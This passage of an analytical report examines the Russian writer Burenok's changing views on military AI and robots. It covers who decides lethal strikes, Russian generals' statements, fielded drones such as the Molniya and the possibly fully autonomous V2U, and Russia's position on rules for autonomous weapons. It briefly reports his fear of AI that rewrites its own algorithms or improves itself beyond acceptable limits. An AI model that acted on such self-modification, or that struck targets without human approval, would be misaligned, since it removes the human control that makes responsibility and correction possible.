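The method is hard to reconcile with his earlier and later writing. In April 2021 he wrote that prewritten rules were unworkable for command because combat situations do not repeat. In 2026 Burenok and colleagues wrote that positional fighting, on a battlefield where little stays hidden, had ruled out operations by template and made each one essentially unique. They also thought success depended on creative plans and on means the enemy did not expect. A library of standard scenarios is a collection of templates, and an enemy who has met the same response several times can prepare for it.

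The three texts are compatible if the library covers only small tasks. Laying mines, delivering ammunition and attacking a single position recur often, even when the operations they belong to do not, and the simulation can adapt a stored plan to the terrain. But Burenok did not limit the library to small tasks. He expected robots to take on more operational and strategic tasks over the next few years, and his own objection to templates applies fully to those tasks.

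The scheme he described is also closer to automation than to AI as he used the term. A system that matches tasks to stored scenarios does not rewrite its own algorithms, so it avoids the danger he warned of in April 2021. But it will fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and he wanted AI in order to handle such situations.

### Who would decide to strike

Burenok's calls to exclude the human can refer to three arrangements, and he calls for different ones in different texts. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapon. With decision support, AI analyses the situation and recommends a strike, and a person approves it. With an autonomous decision, AI selects the target and attacks without human approval.

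| Text | What Burenok asked for or expected | Who decides to strike |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Robots with various levels of autonomy, AI for command, and caution about systems that change their own algorithms | Depends on the level of autonomy |
| Late 2021 | Agreements, national rules and built-in safeguards | Possibly AI, which is the case he worried about |
| 2024 | As few people as possible in the strike cycle | AI if taken literally, people in all his examples |
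| 2025 | Remotely controlled robots, AI that prepares decisions, and more autonomy later | People at first, with a shrinking role |
| 2026 | Creative human planners and masses of more autonomous drones | People plan the operation, but he does not say who approves a strike |

The 2024 article therefore goes furthest, and the 2025 one is more moderate than its language about the human's negative role suggests. The 2026 drone forecast is second-hand, one of several conclusions Burenok and colleagues drew from two articles in the Russian press, by A. Demurenko and R. Pukhov. They predicted that as electronics became smaller and cheaper, huge hordes of mostly small drones with longer range and more autonomy would become the main means of war.

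Burenok did not withdraw his earlier warnings in the later articles. Some of the change is probably due to the circumstances in which he wrote. The late-2021 article came out of a conference on the humanitarian and sociocultural aspects of AI, while he wrote the later ones during a war that was going badly for crewed vehicles. The later articles also deal mostly with machines that armies have or could soon build, so he had little reason to return to the risk of strong AI going mad or improving itself. This does not explain why he dropped the legal problems, which also apply to these machines.

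Remote control solves one of these problems, that of responsibility, because an operator who fires a weapon can stand trial for it. Decision support solves it only if the person has time to think. An officer who receives a recommended target every ten seconds can approve each one but can hardly check it. He would be responsible for strikes he did not really control, which was Burenok's objection in 2021 to blaming the commander. The 2025 article offers little on hacking and reliability beyond a call for research into safer and more dependable robots. The friendly-fire problem that Burenok discussed in 2024 overlaps with humane conduct, but he treated it only as a matter of protecting his own side.

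None of the three wartime articles mentions humanitarian law or an interstate agreement. In 2025 Burenok suggested that tiny robots could secretly damage an enemy's command, communications and life-support systems and "neutralise" its leaders. If life support includes civilian water, heating and power, the robots would damage objects he had named as protected in 2021.

Burenok left Russia's strategic forces, which include its nuclear weapons, out of his proposals. He wrote in 2025 that these forces had not changed at all in the current fighting and that their tasks, structure and composition would stay the same. His plans for robots and faster decisions therefore apply to conventional forces. He based the exemption on what the war had shown about weapons, and did not argue that a human must always control a nuclear launch.

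## How far Burenok reflects Russian military thinking

Burenok is a good guide to Russian military thinking if other Russian officers and officials hold similar views, whether or not they got them from him. Showing that his articles changed Russian weapons or policy would require different evidence, such as a decision that followed one of his proposals.

### How Western analysts read him

Fink calls Burenok an important military thinker and recommends his April 2021 article to Western observers. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who used to work at Moscow think tanks, calls him "one of the most prominent authors on AI in the military field" in the survey that the European Leadership Network published on 13 November 2023. Puranen and Kukkola call him the leading Russian theorist of military AI, but they do not explain why they rank him first.

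Shakirov uses Burenok's work less than these descriptions suggest, as do Puranen and Kukkola. Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network is an annotated bibliography on AI and nuclear weapons, one of four that the network commissioned on different countries. He quotes Burenok for the general point that AI has become one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress. He quotes a different Russian account on the human role in nuclear warning, in which radars detected a missile launch but staff analysed the data and decided whether the detection was valid. Shakirov also introduces Burenok as head of the 46th Institute, nine years after Burenok left, so readers could mistake Burenok's articles for the views of a serving Defence Ministry official.

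Puranen and Kukkola cite two of his texts, both from the magazine Arsenal Otechestva. They use one for his definition of AI and the other, from September 2021, for the claim that AI changes command, air defence and electronic warfare. They do not cite the Military Thought article that Fink reviewed. Their citations and Fink's review are good evidence that specialists know Burenok's work, but they do not show how many Russian officers agree with him.

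### What the generals say

In January 2021, three months before Burenok's article, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in the same journal that the armed forces should introduce AI that could learn by itself and analyse large amounts of data. In Fink's translation, he expected it to help with everything "from intelligence and weapons management to strategic forecasting and decision-making". Burenok lists similar uses, and his definition of AI also includes self-learning. Burenok had been writing about AI since 2018, so the order of the two articles does not show who influenced whom.

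A more recent statement shows where Burenok and the General Staff may differ. Colonel General Vasily Trushin is a deputy chief of the General Staff and chairs the armed forces' Military Scientific Committee. In February 2026 he told the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that people can no longer process enough data to control forces at the necessary speed without technological support. His examples included drones that navigate under jamming, machine vision that helps ground systems find targets, and neural networks that analyse video. But according to TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army*, he concluded that AI is "primarily an operator's assistant, not a decision maker".

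Trushin and Burenok both think people have become too slow. Trushin wants machines to help people keep up, while Burenok wrote in 2024 that armed forces should exclude people from the reconnaissance-strike cycle as far as possible. Burenok's 2025 proposals, in which AI prepares decisions and operators control robots remotely, are much closer to Trushin's position. Trushin's word "primarily" allows exceptions, and a public interview is weak evidence of what the army permits in combat.

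### The wider debate

Puranen and Kukkola offer the broadest comparison. They collected Russian military articles published between January 2014 and October 2024, along with foreign-policy journals, official strategies and statements by political leaders. They marked the references to AI, grouped them by theme, and reduced the themes to seven "core assumptions" about warfare. They did the same for China and found six.

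Burenok's main themes match three of the Russian assumptions: that AI will transform command and control, that robots will fill the battlefield, and that AI will change the nature of military power. The other four are that AI offers a cheap way to counter a richer opponent, that information superiority decides wars, that AI affects nuclear deterrence, and that Russia needs its own AI to remain a sovereign great power. Burenok touches on some of these, as when he writes about propaganda or cheap drones, but they are not central to his work. He is therefore more representative of Russian writing about weapons and command than of the large literature on information warfare. One author in that literature, Il'nitskiy, warned in 2022 of weapons of mass destruction aimed at mental activity.

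Burenok's apparent inconsistency about the human role is common among Russian authors. They usually give AI a supporting role in command but expect the most advanced combat robots to choose targets and act on their own. They think such robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop, and they usually reject the idea of humanlike "terminators". Burenok's 2026 article makes a similar division between creative human planners and increasingly autonomous drones.

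Burenok expects AI to bring more change than most Russian authors do. In 2021 he expected AI systems to have the priority role in confrontations between states. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian authors sometimes talk of a revolution, but mostly fit AI into older ideas about war and treat it as an important tool.

Their method can only partly show whether Burenok is typical. They do not count how many authors hold each view, and they stopped collecting before his 2025 and 2026 articles. Their sample also includes several articles from Armament and Economics, the journal he edits, so some of the agreement between Burenok and "Russian thinking" comes from authors he published. For example, they found that Russian authors connect AI with weapons procurement more directly than Chinese authors do, and cite a 2024 article from his journal on this subject.

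They also warn that these debates do not fully match how the Defence Ministry prepares for war. While military authors imagined new kinds of conflict, the ministry continued to develop weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. A journal article gives its author's view and does not bind the armed forces as doctrine does. Burenok's wartime articles also rely on open sources, many of them press reports, so they reveal little about what the General Staff knows or plans.

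### Other authors in RARAN's journals

No official RARAN programme of AI research is readily found, but the academy's journals give some idea of their authors' interests. In *Armament and Economics*, Leonov, Braitkraits and Pronin wrote in 2023 about using AI in the early design of new weapons. Leonov, Pronin and another co-author returned to the design of responses to military threats in 2024. These subjects are close to Burenok's interest in AI as a tool for weapons planners. In RARAN's *Izvestiya*, Durnev, who wrote the 2018 article with Burenok, and two colleagues argued in 2023 that the risks of AI need assessment. They shared the concern about risk in Burenok's 2021 articles.

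Burenok took seriously the danger that strong AI might improve itself beyond acceptable limits, but Buravlev and Vetoshkin rule out AI that surpasses people, partly because they think AI has no self-awareness, soul or ability to set its own goals. If they are right, some of Burenok's eight problems would not arise. They do accept that AI and people could come into conflict, and their source for this is a short story called "War of the Machines".

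They are much closer to him on what Russia should do. They cite his April 2021 article on military-technical policy and say that falling behind in military AI is the greatest threat to national security. They want planners to work out what AI-enabled weapons should look like over the next five to ten years, whether the defence industry can build them, and whether the State Armament Programme could include them. They also want new tactics, new unit structures, more training for engineers and operators, and a technical standard for military AI.

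They suggest judging how far soldiers can trust such a system by adapting the tests educators use to measure knowledge. This would be useful for routine tasks but insufficient for combat, because an enemy will look for situations the test writers did not think of.

### What Russia has fielded

Trushin's description of AI as an assistant fits most of the Russian systems in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). CSIS drew on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, examinations of captured drones, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts.

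The Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood, shows that military AI can be useful even when its abilities are limited. An operator finds a target and locks on to it. The drone's software then follows the target as a moving shape that stands out from its background, and steers towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. The first Molniya cost about $300, while the Lancet, a more sophisticated drone, costs around $50,000. CSIS puts Molniya-2 launches in September 2025 at about 2,200, compared with about 400 for the Lancet.

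A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on software to guide the final approach. But when the manufacturer publicised Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancets all the way to their targets.

The V2U may be an exception to Trushin's rule. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, which an operator could have used to control them. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment. They carried a computer module made by the American company Nvidia and reportedly ran a neural network trained to recognise objects. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

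Without a radio link, nobody can approve or cancel the strike once the drone is in the air, so the software has to complete the attack alone. The missing modem does not show how much freedom the software has in choosing a target, because the crew could have loaded a route, a search area or a list of permitted targets before launch.

CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled above them, and then struck. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group of drones. But V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

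There is even less evidence for the swarms that Burenok expected in 2021. That year the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a large drone that was supposed to direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded the drone, and the Ukrainian soldiers CSIS interviewed had not seen such swarms. This supports Burenok's 2025 statement that nobody had yet used group control in real combat missions, although the V2U flights may be an early form of it.

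None of these drones clearly meets Burenok's definition of AI, because nothing shows that their software keeps learning once it is in use. Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E, a ground system, comes closer. It collects images from a user's drones, retrains their recognition software on those images, and sends the new version back. CSIS describes its design but not its use in combat.

These differences in definition affect any judgement of how much progress Russia has made with military AI. In December 2025 Puranen and Kukkola called AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war in Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with more than 2,000 Molniya drone launches in a month, unless they use "AI" to mean something much more ambitious than guiding a drone to a target.

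### Rules for autonomous weapons

Burenok differs most clearly from official policy in his late-2021 proposals for an interstate agreement and for international and national rules on military AI. Russian diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations on such weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. According to CSIS, Russian officials want as few restrictions as possible, whereas China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons.

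Like the Russian government, Burenok started from existing humanitarian law. But he thought the law needed new agreements and technical safeguards to work, which is more than Russia has supported.

Russia has not moved towards his national rules either. A draft law on AI that the government put forward for public discussion in March 2026 would set rules for developers, businesses and users from September 2027, but it explicitly exempts defence and security.

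States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. They have asked a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so Russia can block a text it opposes. An agreement could achieve some of what Burenok wanted in 2021, but there is no sign that he helped shape Russia's position.

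### Evidence of influence

The clearest evidence of Burenok's influence comes from outside AI. Research he led on deterrence contributed to a concept that is now in Russian doctrine, and the ministry's method for choosing military technologies draws on a book he co-wrote. These examples make it plausible that officials also listen to him about AI, but similar evidence linking his AI articles to a funded programme is hard to find.

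The State Armament Programme is classified, as CSIS notes, so outsiders cannot check whether any of its projects follow Burenok's proposals. Buravlev and Vetoshkin suggested in his journal that the programme might include AI-enabled weapons, but their suggestion is not evidence that the state funded such weapons.

The state was also interested in AI before Burenok published his 2018 article. In September 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Putin called AI a military priority in 2020, the state declared it a priority for the next armament programme in 2021, and the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for its use in 2022. Burenok may have advised on some of these decisions, but he may also have been responding to demand from above.

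His wartime proposals came after similar changes were already under way. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages, and the state financed mass production once the drones had proved useful. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a combined drone unit and training centre, and in December it announced a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Burenok published his article on robotizing land weapons in 2025 and his proposal for a looser programme to buy commercial products in 2026. By then the army was already using robots and commercial products, and he was asking planners to catch up with existing practice.
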